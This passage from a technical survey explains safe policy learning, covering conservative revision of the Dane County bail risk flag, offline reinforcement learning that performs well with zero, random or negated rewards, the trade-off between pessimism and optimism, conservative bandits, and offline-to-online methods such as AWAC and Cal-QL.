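Here π is a candidate rule, m is any set of outcomes consistent with the data and assumptions, and V is the average value. The old rule's value doesn't depend on m, because the county was already using it and recorded the results. Where the candidate and the old rule agree, their values cancel. The old rule scores zero in this comparison, so a new rule can be chosen only if its value is higher than the old rule's even under the least favorable assumptions that the data allow.

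The group of cases without scores made the bounds tighter because it let the researchers estimate the effect of showing the PSA at each point total. They then made their assumptions about these effects, which probably vary less from person to person than offense rates do. They also widened the bounds to allow for sampling error, using an 80 percent confidence level.

Comparing rules also requires a value for each outcome. The researchers gave raising the flag a weight of 1 and a violent offense a weight of u, so u is the number of flags that would be as bad as one violent offense. They regard the choice of u as a decision for policymakers and the affected communities, so they reported results for a range of values.

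### Raising the threshold from 4 to 6

To decide how quickly the effect could change from one point total to the next, the researchers looked at the largest jump between neighboring totals. It was 0.016 among people without a flag and 0.433 among people with one. They multiplied both numbers by a safety factor between 1 and 10. With a factor of 3, the effect of leaving someone unflagged could change by at most 0.048 per point.

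As a simplified example, suppose that showing the PSA made no difference to violent offenses at 3 points, where there is no flag, or at 5 points, where there is one. People with 5 points are two points away from the nearest unflagged group, so leaving them unflagged would raise their rate of violent offenses by at most 9.6 percentage points. Removing the flag gains 1 and loses at most 0.096 × u, so the change passes if u is below about 10.4. For people with 4 points, who are one point away, the limit is about 20.8.

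With the real data and a safety factor of 3, the method raised the threshold to 6 at moderate values of u and returned it to 4 once u reached 13. When u was 7 or less, a threshold of at least 6 passed even with a safety factor of 10. Raising the threshold to 6 would remove 95 percent of flags.

Such a large change could pass because the flag appeared to accomplish little. At 4 points, showing the judge the PSA hardly affected bail decisions. At 5 points, it increased the share of people given cash bail by more than 30 percentage points, with no meaningful drop in violent offenses. Violent offenses fell only at 6 points, the highest total in the data.

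At higher values of u, the method returns to the old threshold because the worst case if the flag is removed becomes bad enough to outweigh the savings. This doesn't show that flagging people at 4 points prevents enough violence to be worthwhile. The old rule doesn't have to pass the same test. If the county had started with a threshold of 6, the method would have required strong evidence before lowering it to 4.

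Lowering the threshold could not have passed here. With a safety factor of 3, the effect of a flag could change by 1.3 per point, but an effect on the chance of an offense cannot exceed 1 in either direction. The assumption therefore puts almost no limit on what flags might do to people with fewer than 4 points.

For a realistic value of u, Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey by Stevenson and Mayson in which half of the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in jail. Measured against one month of detention, u is therefore between 1/6 and 6, and the threshold would change at any value in that range. But a flag does much less harm than a month in jail, because it only sometimes leads to detention. If one flag in four caused a month of detention, the upper figure would be 24 flags per assault, and with a safety factor of 3 the old threshold would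 return. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a higher benchmark may be appropriate.

### Changes that depend on stronger assumptions

The researchers also tried keeping the threshold at 4 and changing the points for each risk factor, assuming that the factors' effects add up. At the 80 percent level, the method never raised the flag when they rated a violent offense and a flag as equally bad, and it returned to the original rule when they rated the offense as at least 14 times as bad. Between those ratios, it gave less weight to prior violent convictions and to a current violent offense.

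The additive assumption is open to doubt. For flagged people, a test gave some evidence that the factors interact (p = 0.067). When the researchers allowed pairs of factors to interact, no change to the rule passed at any reasonable confidence level unless a violent offense was counted as no worse than a flag. Some combinations, such as a current violent offense with three prior violent convictions, always trigger the flag, so the data include no unflagged people with them.

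The main analysis makes an even more important assumption by assigning a penalty to the flag itself. Raising a flag costs almost nothing once the PSA is in place, and most of the harm comes from what the judge does in response. The main analysis therefore treats removing flags at 4 points as a large improvement, although the judge mostly ignored them. In the supplement, the researchers moved the penalty from the flag to the judge's decision to set cash bail. No change to the rule then passed with any allowance for sampling error, because the PSA's effects on the judge and on later offenses were both too small and uncertain.

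The two six-level scores were even harder to revise. The researchers would have needed to see people with any given risk factor at all six levels to estimate additive effects, which the scoring formula prevents. Reducing the scores to "high" and "low" narrowed the bounds, but sampling error still ruled out any safe change.

### A matrix that could only become harsher

The matrix combines just two scores, so some changes to it might have seemed easier to justify. The researchers again assumed that the scores' effects add together, and this time the assumption favored harsher changes.

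The matrix recommends a signature bond for people who score 3 for both missing court and new crime. To estimate what recommending cash bail to them would do, we can combine evidence from people who score 3 for missing court and 5 for new crime with evidence from people with the reverse scores, since both groups get a cash bail recommendation. But nobody with a 5 or 6 on either score gets a signature bond recommendation, so even under the additive assumption, we have no evidence to combine for estimating the effect of a more lenient recommendation to those people.

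The data could therefore justify recommending cash bail for more people, but could justify recommending it for fewer only if a violent offense was treated as only about as bad as a cash bail recommendation. When the researchers ignored sampling error and treated a violent offense as worse, the method recommended cash bail for people with middling scores on both risks. With even a slight allowance for sampling error, it returned the existing matrix. Only three cases with a cash bail recommendation had a new-crime score of 3, so the estimates there were very uncertain.

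More data could make this lock-in worse. If the county kept the same matrix for another ten years, it might collect enough cases to support harsher recommendations, but it still could not test whether leniency is justified at high scores. Whether the method favors harshness or leniency depends on which recommendations the old rule happened to give, and for the violence flag it favored leniency.

### The case for caution and its price

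Ben-Michael and colleagues argue that when decisions have such serious consequences, policymakers should be able to limit the chance that a new system does worse than the old one. A mistaken change could lead to more violence or more people in jail. Their simulation shows how badly ordinary extrapolation can go wrong. They also recommend considering only limited changes to an existing system, because the data are unlikely to support a complete redesign and officials may not adopt one.

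Their safety theorem is weaker than this argument might suggest. If the assumptions are correct, then with probability at least 1 − α − δ the new rule falls short of the old one by no more than

6U(K − 1) × [ R + 2√( ln((K − 1)/δ) / n ) ].

U is the largest possible utility in absolute terms, K is the number of possible recommendations, n is the number of cases, R measures how easily the set of candidate rules can overfit, and 1 − α is the confidence level. For the violence flag, with u at 10, δ at 0.05 and all 1,891 cases, the second term alone allows a loss of about 4.8 per person. Flagging every arrested person for no benefit would reduce utility by at most 1 per person. As with SPIBB, the theorem supports the method in principle, but its guarantee is too loose to be useful at this sample size.

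Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the guarantee also depends on the utility function, which the policymaker sets, so it may not hold for people who would weigh the outcomes differently. An arrested person who loses a job after two weeks in jail might weigh the harm of a needless flag very differently than a county official would.

Choosing the option with the best worst case builds in a strong preference for the status quo. If a change could gain 10 or lose 1, and the data don't show which, this method keeps the old rule. Minimizing the largest possible regret would favor the change, because wrongly keeping the old rule could miss a gain of 10, while wrongly changing it could lose only 1. The researchers mention this alternative and a Bayesian one that gives less weight to unlikely possibilities. They also stress that a lack of strong evidence for change does not make the status quo desirable.

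*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the same trial, found some evidence that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent offenses. In particular, more people who would not have offended if released would have been given cash bail. In the cases where the judge did not see the scores, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people and the judge set it for 25 percent.

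The harm in Dane County was probably limited, because the judge often disagreed with the PSA. Showing the judge the scores increased agreement by about 6 percentage points but left the overall rate of cash bail almost unchanged, at 26 percent. This fits the wider literature. Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine* that when judges get advice from AI tools, their bail and sentencing decisions have changed only a little, if at all. A judge who followed the recommendations more closely would pass on more of the rule's errors.

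### What a small random variation would have revealed

If the PSA had dropped the flag at random for one in ten people with 4 or 5 points, with the judge still making the final decision, the county would have had direct evidence about unflagged people at those totals. The researchers would then not have needed to assume that effects change gradually. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the tradeoff between safety and finding the best policy disappears when the old policy includes some randomness and so has overlap.

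The sample would still have to be large enough to show whether the flag prevents enough violence to justify it. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged people, and a violent offense rate of around 10 percent, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. If a violent offense is ten times as bad as a flag, the flag is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one offense for every ten people flagged. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, so a finding of no difference would be enough to drop the flag. If a violent offense is 50 times as bad, the flag needs to prevent only one offense for every 50 people flagged, a difference of 2 percentage points. Reducing the uncertainty to that level would take about 1,700 people in each group, and the whole trial had 1,891 cases.

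The most useful variation in the matrix would have been to occasionally recommend a signature bond for people with a score of 5. Even a few hundred such cases would have provided evidence for leniency that the existing system could not produce.

Randomizing bail recommendations raises ethical problems whether it makes them harsher or more lenient. Randomly recommending cash bail for people whom the rule would otherwise release could put them in jail for the sake of research. Random leniency may expose others to violence without their consent. Two people with identical records would also get different recommendations by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that ethical and logistical obstacles can make it impossible to randomize an algorithm's output.

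These objections are strongest for large or harsh changes. The Dane County trial already randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation. Lenient variations close to the cutoff would add less risk than random increases in severity, provided the judge could overrule them and the total expected loss were capped. Keeping a fixed rule also raises an ethical problem, since any mistake in it affects everyone with the same scores and may never be discovered.

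Existing differences in how a rule treats groups can sometimes take the place of an experiment. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) gives a method for revising rules whose cutoffs differ between groups. If one group qualifies for a program at a score of 50 and another at 60, people in the first group with scores in the 50s provide evidence about what the program might do for similar people in the second. The method requires assumptions about how the groups differ. Under those assumptions, the new rule does no worse than the old one, apart from an error that shrinks as data accumulate.

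In a larger trial in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, used variation in the judge's decisions instead. They assume that the PSA and the police affidavit contain everything the judge knows about a case, so they can compare similar cases that received different bail decisions. The judge in this trial was harsher than the PSA, and required cash bail in 82 percent of cases without the scores and 76 percent with them.

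Imai and colleagues then searched for the best threshold for the violence flag without requiring it to beat the old rule in the worst case. In preliminary results for missed court dates, the best threshold raised the proportion of people given cash bail by as much as 31 percent or lowered it by as much as 6 percent, depending on how much weight they gave to different harms. They are planning a randomized trial of a new score that accounts for what would happen under either bail decision.

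## Offline learning that does well with the wrong rewards

In Dane County, the choice of a new rule depended heavily on how many flags the researchers counted as equal to one violent offense. Other systems that learn from fixed data respond far less to the values their designers choose. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on recorded movements after replacing the true rewards with useless or misleading ones, and many of the robots still performed well.

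### Zero, random and negated rewards

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. At each step, its true reward is 1 for staying upright plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Li and colleagues kept the recorded movements but set every reward to zero, replaced each one with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward, which penalizes the hopper for staying upright and moving forward.

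They then trained ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm that judges a policy by unfavorable value estimates consistent with the data. On a scale where random movement scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the behavior policy, which gathered one of the datasets, scored 44.3. ATAC scored 84.8 with the true rewards and more than 91 with each of the wrong ones. The behavior policy stayed upright for 457 steps on average, while the policies trained on wrong rewards nearly always reached the 1,000-step limit.

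The table gives ATAC's scores on some of the datasets from the D4RL benchmark. The two-legged walker can also fall, but the half-cheetah's runs always last 1,000 steps. A "training history" contains what a robot did while it was learning.

| Robot and data | Average in data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
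| Hopper, training history | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, partly trained | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, training history | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

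The full results cover 15 datasets and three wrong rewards, or 45 combinations. ATAC matched or beat the average score in the data in 41 of them and beat plain imitation in 31. It scored higher than it did with the true rewards in only seven, all on the hopper. It failed most clearly on the half-cheetah dataset that mixes partly trained and expert runs, where every wrong reward led to a policy worse than the average run in the data.

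Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs with noise added to its movements. On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true rewards and 92 percent with the negated ones. But on a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded 72 percent of the time with the true rewards and only 35 percent with zero rewards, while imitation succeeded 88 percent of the time.

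### Information that the rewards did not carry

The wrong rewards contained no useful guidance, but the algorithms received some information about the task in other ways. For the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each run that ended in a fall. If they had kept these steps, the data would have included falling as a permanent state, and an agent could have stayed within the data by lying on the ground.

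To check the effect of deleting the falls, they also deleted them from the data with the true rewards. On the hopper data gathered by random movement, this raised ATAC's score with the true rewards from 5.6 to 18.8. ATAC had scored 22.6 with zero rewards, so most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards came from deleting the falls. On the partly trained walker data, CQL, another popular algorithm, scored 81.4 with true rewards and only 2.0 with zero rewards. But it also scored only 2.1 with true rewards once the falls were deleted, so the wrong rewards probably didn't cause the failure.

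For the robot arm, the researchers marked each success as a permanent end state, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. They note that the original environment does not mark successes this way and that its data would generally not have the helpful bias.

They also chose each algorithm's settings separately for every dataset and reward, using a few trial runs scored by the true reward. Someone with only a wrong reward could not do this. So the results show that training with wrong rewards can produce good policies, but a user might not know which settings to choose.

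### How pessimism keeps the agent within the data

A small gridworld shows how a policy can reach a goal without a useful reward. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. In the data, every run that touched the lava stopped early, while the others continued to the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

Li and colleagues used a pessimistic algorithm that starts from the lowest possible values. It learned the same successful policy whether the rewards were zero, random or negated. Imitation failed because it also copied the moves that led into lava.

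As a simplified example, suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead, chooses among recorded runs and counts every step beyond the records as −1. With zero rewards, a run that hit the lava after 10 steps scores −90, because the remaining 90 steps are unknown. A run that wandered until a 50-step limit scores −50. A run that reached the key scores 0, since the agent can remain there. Negating the true rewards changes these totals to −89, −50 and −1, so the run that reached the key still scores highest.

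The general result is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximize the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the support of the data.

Pessimism has this effect because it allows for rewards outside the data that are much worse than any inside. If the possible loss from leaving the data outweighs anything the recorded rewards could offer, the algorithm will choose only policies that stay inside. The recorded rewards then affect only the choice among those policies. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct" and prove that ATAC and several other algorithms have it, assuming the data cover everything the best policy would do.

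The constraint applies to the whole rest of a run, while SPIBB's threshold applies to each action separately. A policy can copy a recorded action at every step and still reach a state the data doesn't cover, for example if a human supervisor used to intervene just before a crash.

### When the data point toward the goal

Staying within the data leads to good behavior only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias*. Data have this bias if every policy that stays within them and nearly maximizes one of the wrong rewards also comes close to the best possible value under the true reward. The strength of the bias is 1/ε, where ε is the largest shortfall from that value among these policies, so the bias is infinite if they all achieve it.

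The hopper data have this bias because bad runs end in falls and good runs last longer. Data from an optimal policy have it too, since an agent can stay within such data only by behaving optimally. Data from a good expert who occasionally takes terrible actions may not have it. An imitator will mostly avoid those actions because they are rare, but they are still in the data, so an agent trained offline with a wrong reward could favor them.

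Li and colleagues estimate the strength of the bias as

best score / (best score − lowest score with a wrong reward).

If 100 is the best score, the estimate from ATAC's results is about 12 for the partly trained hopper and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah data. This estimate can only describe how well the method worked after the fact, because calculating it requires training the policies and scoring them with the true reward.

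Positive bias can make a system safer when it is easier to recognize unsafe behavior than to decide how heavily to penalize it. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets for simulated robots and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC met the safety limit in nine tasks, while the best specialized safe-learning method for each task, which could also use the unsafe records, met it in seven. The approach failed badly on the tasks that involve driving in a circle, where ATAC's measured safety violations were about three to six times the limit.

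### When a correct reward changes nothing

The constraint that protects a policy from a mistaken reward can also prevent a correct reward from improving it. If the hopper's designers wanted it to move backward, rewarding backward motion would be correct. But when ATAC was trained on the negated reward, which includes a reward for backward motion, the hopper still moved forward almost as well as an expert.

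Li and colleagues warn that data may also be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward will not produce the right behavior. Their experiments concentrate on positive bias, so this warning rests mainly on the theory. For example, suppose the recording in the gridworld had instead stopped when the agent touched the key after 20 steps, so the data contained no evidence that it could stay there. With the true reward, this run would score 1 − 80 = −79, while wandering for 50 steps would still score −50. The agent would avoid the key unless the reward for touching it were more than 30.

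Something similar could happen in a hospital whose records end when patients recover and go home. A pessimistic system that treated the missing days as unknown could favor treatments that keep patients in the hospital. Raising the reward for recovery might not fix this, but marking discharge as a good final outcome would.

The problem also affects attempts to remove social bias. Li and colleagues point out that offline learning can reproduce racial or gender bias in its data and that relabeling the rewards cannot easily correct it. For example, if a lender's records contain no loans to a certain group, adding a reward for such loans does not provide evidence about how they would turn out, so a strongly pessimistic policy would continue to refuse them.

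### Broader data make the reward matter more

Li and colleagues found that more varied data, which researchers often recommend collecting, can make an algorithm more vulnerable to a wrong reward. With the partly trained hopper data, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward and at least 91.5 with the wrong ones. With the more varied training history, it scored 101.5 with the true reward but 48.1 with the negated one. The more varied data gave ATAC more ways to stay within the data, so the reward had more influence over which one it chose.

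The half-cheetah results follow the same pattern. Adding expert runs to the partly trained ones raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 51.2 to 91.5, while its scores with the wrong rewards stayed between 41 and 47. The datasets also differ in quality, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of variety.

An independent study by Shin, Dragan and Brown supports the explanation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that on many standard datasets, replacing all rewards with zero or a constant gave results similar to or better than those from the true rewards. The exceptions were datasets with highly varied behavior or several tasks. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), shows that with zero rewards one of the algorithms reduces to imitating the behavior in the data.

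Shin and colleagues also showed that a new reward can produce new behavior when the data are varied. Their dataset recorded a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. They asked a person to compare short clips, preferring those that fit a counterclockwise circuit, and learned a reward from the answers. The resulting policy circled the maze, although no recorded run contained a complete circuit. This gives designers a reason to collect varied data if they expect to correct the goal later, or to keep the data narrow if they trust the demonstrations more than the reward.

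*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the wrong-reward test as a control, training policies on both true and zero rewards before judging the rewards it learned. On most of its tasks, the true reward gave the best performance and the zero reward the worst. The paper also notes that algorithms trained only on expert data largely ignore rewards. This narrows the original finding without contradicting it, since the reward should matter when the data allow both good and bad behavior.

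### Is pessimism the right default?

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents pessimism as a design principle for offline learning, but notes that pessimistic methods avoid poorly covered options even when their true value is high. The main argument for pessimism is that it requires less coverage from the data. Jiang and Xie explain that without pessimism, the usual guarantees require data that cover every candidate policy. A pessimistic method can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the others poorly.

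Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether this makes pessimism optimal. They studied a single choice among k options and compared rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average reward + α/√n,

where n is the number of records. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is neutral and a positive α is optimistic. For the clinic with 2,000 records of its usual treatment and three of the alternative, α = −1 gives scores of 0.58 and 0.42, so the clinic keeps the usual treatment. With α at 0 or 1, it switches.

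Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule have the same worst-case loss to within a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. That loss depends on the option with the fewest records. In the clinic, a pessimistic rule does badly if the alternative is much better than the usual treatment, and an optimistic rule does badly if the alternative is much worse.

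The rules need different things from the data to do well:

| Rule | What the data must cover well |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | At least one good option |
| Optimistic | Every option worse than some good option |
| Neutral | Some good option and every option worse than it |

The pessimistic requirement is usually the easiest to meet. Xiao and colleagues considered k options, of which m, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one record each. By their bounds, the pessimistic rule is better than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is one half when one of two options is well recorded, and 251/252 when five of ten are. In the ten-option case, optimism has the advantage only if the five well-recorded options are exactly the five worst.

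Real data do not cover a random set of options. A competent incumbent favors good options, which strengthens the case for pessimism, but the case reverses if the incumbent systematically avoids the best ones. In simulations with 100 options, the optimistic rule won when the incumbent rarely tried the best options and covered the rest evenly. In that situation, a pessimistic rule would preserve the incumbent's mistake.

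Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can stay within a fixed factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. They did find a standard that favors the pessimistic rule, in which loss is measured relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. The pessimistic rule is nearly optimal by this standard, while the losses of the other two can be arbitrarily large in comparison. But the standard allows larger losses when the best option has few records, so it does little to penalize the failures that lead to lock-in.

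These results seem to conflict with the work of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who found pessimism optimal in many settings. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, explain that the two analyses make different assumptions about the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix how well the data cover the best option, while Xiao and colleagues fix only the number of records for each option, so the best one may be among the least recorded.

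Recent experiments without pessimism have had mixed results. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, began with two options, one that gives a reward half the time and one that never appears in the data. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the familiar option. Their Bayesian agent averaged over plausible values of the unknown option and briefly tried it after deployment. It earned slightly less reward than the penalized agent when the unknown option was worse, and much more when it was clearly better.

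They then tested a version of this agent on 33 robot datasets. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty for uncertainty raised its score on the partly trained hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8. Without the penalty, it scored well below ATAC's 94.0 with zero rewards, even when it had the true reward. The algorithms differ in other ways, but this suggests that avoiding unfamiliar situations matters more than the reward on that dataset.

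Removing one form of caution may also leave another in place. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that pessimism limits generalization, and they describe their method as free of it. The method doesn't penalize uncertainty, but it keeps a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

The best default also depends on how long a policy will be in use and whether it can keep learning. Sentenac and colleagues show that pessimism works better for short deployments and optimism for long ones. If the clinic will treat only ten more patients before reviewing its policy, trying the alternative on several of them could do more harm than good. If it will treat 10,000, the same trial would involve only a tiny fraction of them, and it could reveal a better treatment that the clinic would otherwise never adopt. Their algorithm starts cautiously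 and experiments more as the deployment continues. They prove that, at any point, it performs nearly as well as the better of the two approaches.

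## Trying new actions without falling below the old policy

One way to limit the losses from trying new actions is to cap how far total results may fall behind what the old policy would have achieved. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but must never be more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue.

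In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. In the conservative version, one of the actions is the incumbent, and after every round t the learner must satisfy

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Here μ₀ is the incumbent's average reward per round, and α is the share of it that the learner may lose.

### Saving up for a trial

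Suppose the incumbent earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1, so the learner needs an average of 0.45. Each round with the incumbent adds 0.05 to a margin, which Wu and colleagues call the budget. A new action might earn nothing, and a single trial would then use up 0.45 of the budget. The learner therefore has to play the incumbent nine times before the first trial. After ten rounds it has earned at least 4.5, which is 90 percent of the 5 the incumbent would have earned.

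Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats the following steps:

1. For each action, calculate a range of plausible average rewards from the results so far.
2. Select the action with the highest upper limit.
3. Add up the reward from all past rounds and the coming one, using the lower limit for every new action.
4. If this total meets the requirement, take the selected action. Otherwise, play the incumbent.

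The algorithm is thus optimistic about which action to try and pessimistic about whether it can afford to try it.

Suppose the new action's results average 0.6. The lower limit of the simple 95 percent confidence interval from the clinic example stays at zero for the first five results, so each of the first six trials requires nine incumbent rounds. The limit then starts to rise, and because the algorithm also applies the new limit to past trials, it recovers some of the margin set aside for them. About 11 more incumbent rounds, or 65 in total, are enough to cover all later trials. The actual algorithm would need more, because it uses wider intervals that must hold in every round at once.

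### What the constraint costs

*Regret* is the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. For Conservative UCB, it is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where n is the number of rounds, K is the number of new actions and L is a factor that grows very slowly with n. An ordinary learner without the constraint already has regret of the order of the first term. The second term is the price of the constraint. In the example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20, and it would be 200 if the company could lose only 1 percent. This price barely grows with n, so it becomes negligible per round if the learner runs for long enough.

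A simpler method plays only the incumbent until the margin covers the worst that could happen in all later rounds. That multiplies the first term by 1/(αμ₀), which greatly increases regret over a long run. Wu and colleagues also prove that any learner that satisfies the constraint has regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) in some environments. Alternating between the incumbent and trials is therefore close to optimal in the worst case.

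The constraint alone gives weak protection. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) points out that it allows losses to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a learner could earn 10 percent less than the incumbent forever. Conservative UCB's regret bound rules this out. In simulations where the incumbent earned 0.5, one other action was better and three were worse, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of the unconstrained learner.

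These results assume that each action's average reward stays the same. If rewards can change in any way over time, Wu and colleagues' bound on the reward lost to the safety constraint grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 in the example. They do not know whether a better algorithm could reduce this loss.

### When no loss is allowed

If the new action might earn nothing, the learner must play the incumbent for (1 − α)/α rounds before first trying it. That is 9 rounds when α is 10 percent and 99 when it is 1 percent. If α is 1 in 10,000 and the learner has 10,000 rounds, the first trial comes in the last round, too late to use the result.

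When α is zero, the incumbent earns exactly the reward the learner needs, so playing it adds nothing to the margin. The learner can then never try an untested action, even one that would earn 1 every time, unless it already knows that the action is at least as good as the incumbent. It can't find this out later, because it gets no new evidence about the action without trying it.

A learner can try new actions without expecting to do worse than the incumbent if the incumbent varies its own actions, which the bail rule in Dane County did not do. According to *Prudent-Banker*, keeping the total loss below a constant generally means very high worst-case regret when the incumbent always takes the same action, but not when it gives every action some probability. For example, if the incumbent takes a new action once in 100 rounds, copying it for 10,000 rounds produces about 100 trials with no expected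 loss relative to the incumbent. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) also uses an incumbent that gives every action some probability, and allows a total loss that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Limits on every round

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the margin to problems where the situation changes from round to round, such as a website with different visitors. The learner can still offset a bad result for one visitor with good results for others. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the incumbent's.

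Under this rule, earlier gains can't offset later losses, so each trial must be small enough to be safe on its own. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) mixes a small random change into the incumbent's action. If the incumbent earns 0.5 and a completely random action could earn as little as −1, the random part can make up about 3 percent of the mixture without the expected reward falling below 0.45. This works for something like a dose, if a small change has a proportionally small effect, but not for a choice between surgery and no surgery.

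Another approach is to choose at random between the incumbent and an experimental policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for sequences of decisions, using pessimistic cost estimates to set the odds. If the incumbent has a 90 percent chance of running each time, it runs an average of nine times before each experimental run. Before the random choice, the expected cost of each run is within the limit, but an experimental run may still exceed it.

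### Learning from comparisons

Users often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score each one. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, show that the usual margin test can fail with such comparisons. They reveal only the difference between two options, so a low estimate of an option's absolute value may never rise, and the learner may keep falling back on the incumbent.

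They instead score each option by its probability of beating the best one available. Falling back on the incumbent also has to work differently, because comparing it with itself gives a random result that the learner can't learn from. Their algorithm pairs the incumbent with a promising option it is still uncertain about, so it keeps learning while it rebuilds the margin.

In their simulations, the constrained algorithms always stayed within the limit, while the unconstrained versions exceeded it early in nearly all settings. But only the better of the two options shown counts toward the limit. This matters little in search, where a poor result next to a good one does little harm, but a poor treatment would still harm the patient who received it.

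### Why practice can make a trained agent worse

A robot can learn from recordings first and then improve through practice, an approach called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. The pretrained policy is now the old policy, and the methods that kept it safe during offline training can cause two problems once the robot starts to practice.

A penalty tied to the old data continues to discourage better actions. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, trained a simulated half-cheetah on 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs using BEAR, an offline method that limits how far the policy can move from a model of the behavior in the data. The policy started well but improved very slowly with practice. When they loosened the limit, performance fell at first. They suggest the behavior model was at fault, because it fit the data less and less well as new experience arrived.

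Their own method, AWAC, doesn't need such a model. It imitates recorded actions, both old and new, and gives each one a weight of

exp( advantage/λ ),

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. With λ at 0.5, an action worth 1 more than another gets 7.4 times its weight. This is the same factor as under a KL penalty with β at 0.5, but the data now include the agent's own recent actions, so the behavior it stays close to can improve. If the agent imitated only its latest actions each time, an action with a probability of 1 percent would rise to 7, 36 and then 80 percent in three rounds. The old recordings make the actual change slower. In simulation, a robotic hand learned to turn a pen to a target position with the equivalent of about 20 minutes of practice.

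The second problem comes from pessimistic value estimates. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. Suppose the pretrained policy's action earns 0.7, but CQL estimates its value at 0.1. During practice, the agent tries another action and earns 0.3. Because 0.3 is higher than the 0.1 estimate, the agent abandons the better action and has to learn it again later.

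Cal-QL stops the penalty from pushing estimates below the value of the behavior policy. If that policy earns 0.5, the estimate for the good action stays at about 0.5 or higher, and an action that earns 0.3 no longer looks better. An action that earns 0.6 could still look better than the good action, so the protection depends on how good the behavior policy was.

Across 11 tasks, CQL's average score rose from 42 to 71 with practice, while Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. On the pen task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL also lost about half as much reward during practice. Its average regret was 0.22 and CQL's was 0.41, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The floor helped most with narrow datasets, where CQL's estimates were furthest below the true values.

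### Relaxing the anchor during practice

Nakamoto and colleagues kept the old data in the training mix. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) studied agents that no longer had these data. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, the success rate of agents trained with Cal-QL started at 68 percent and fell to zero early in their practice.

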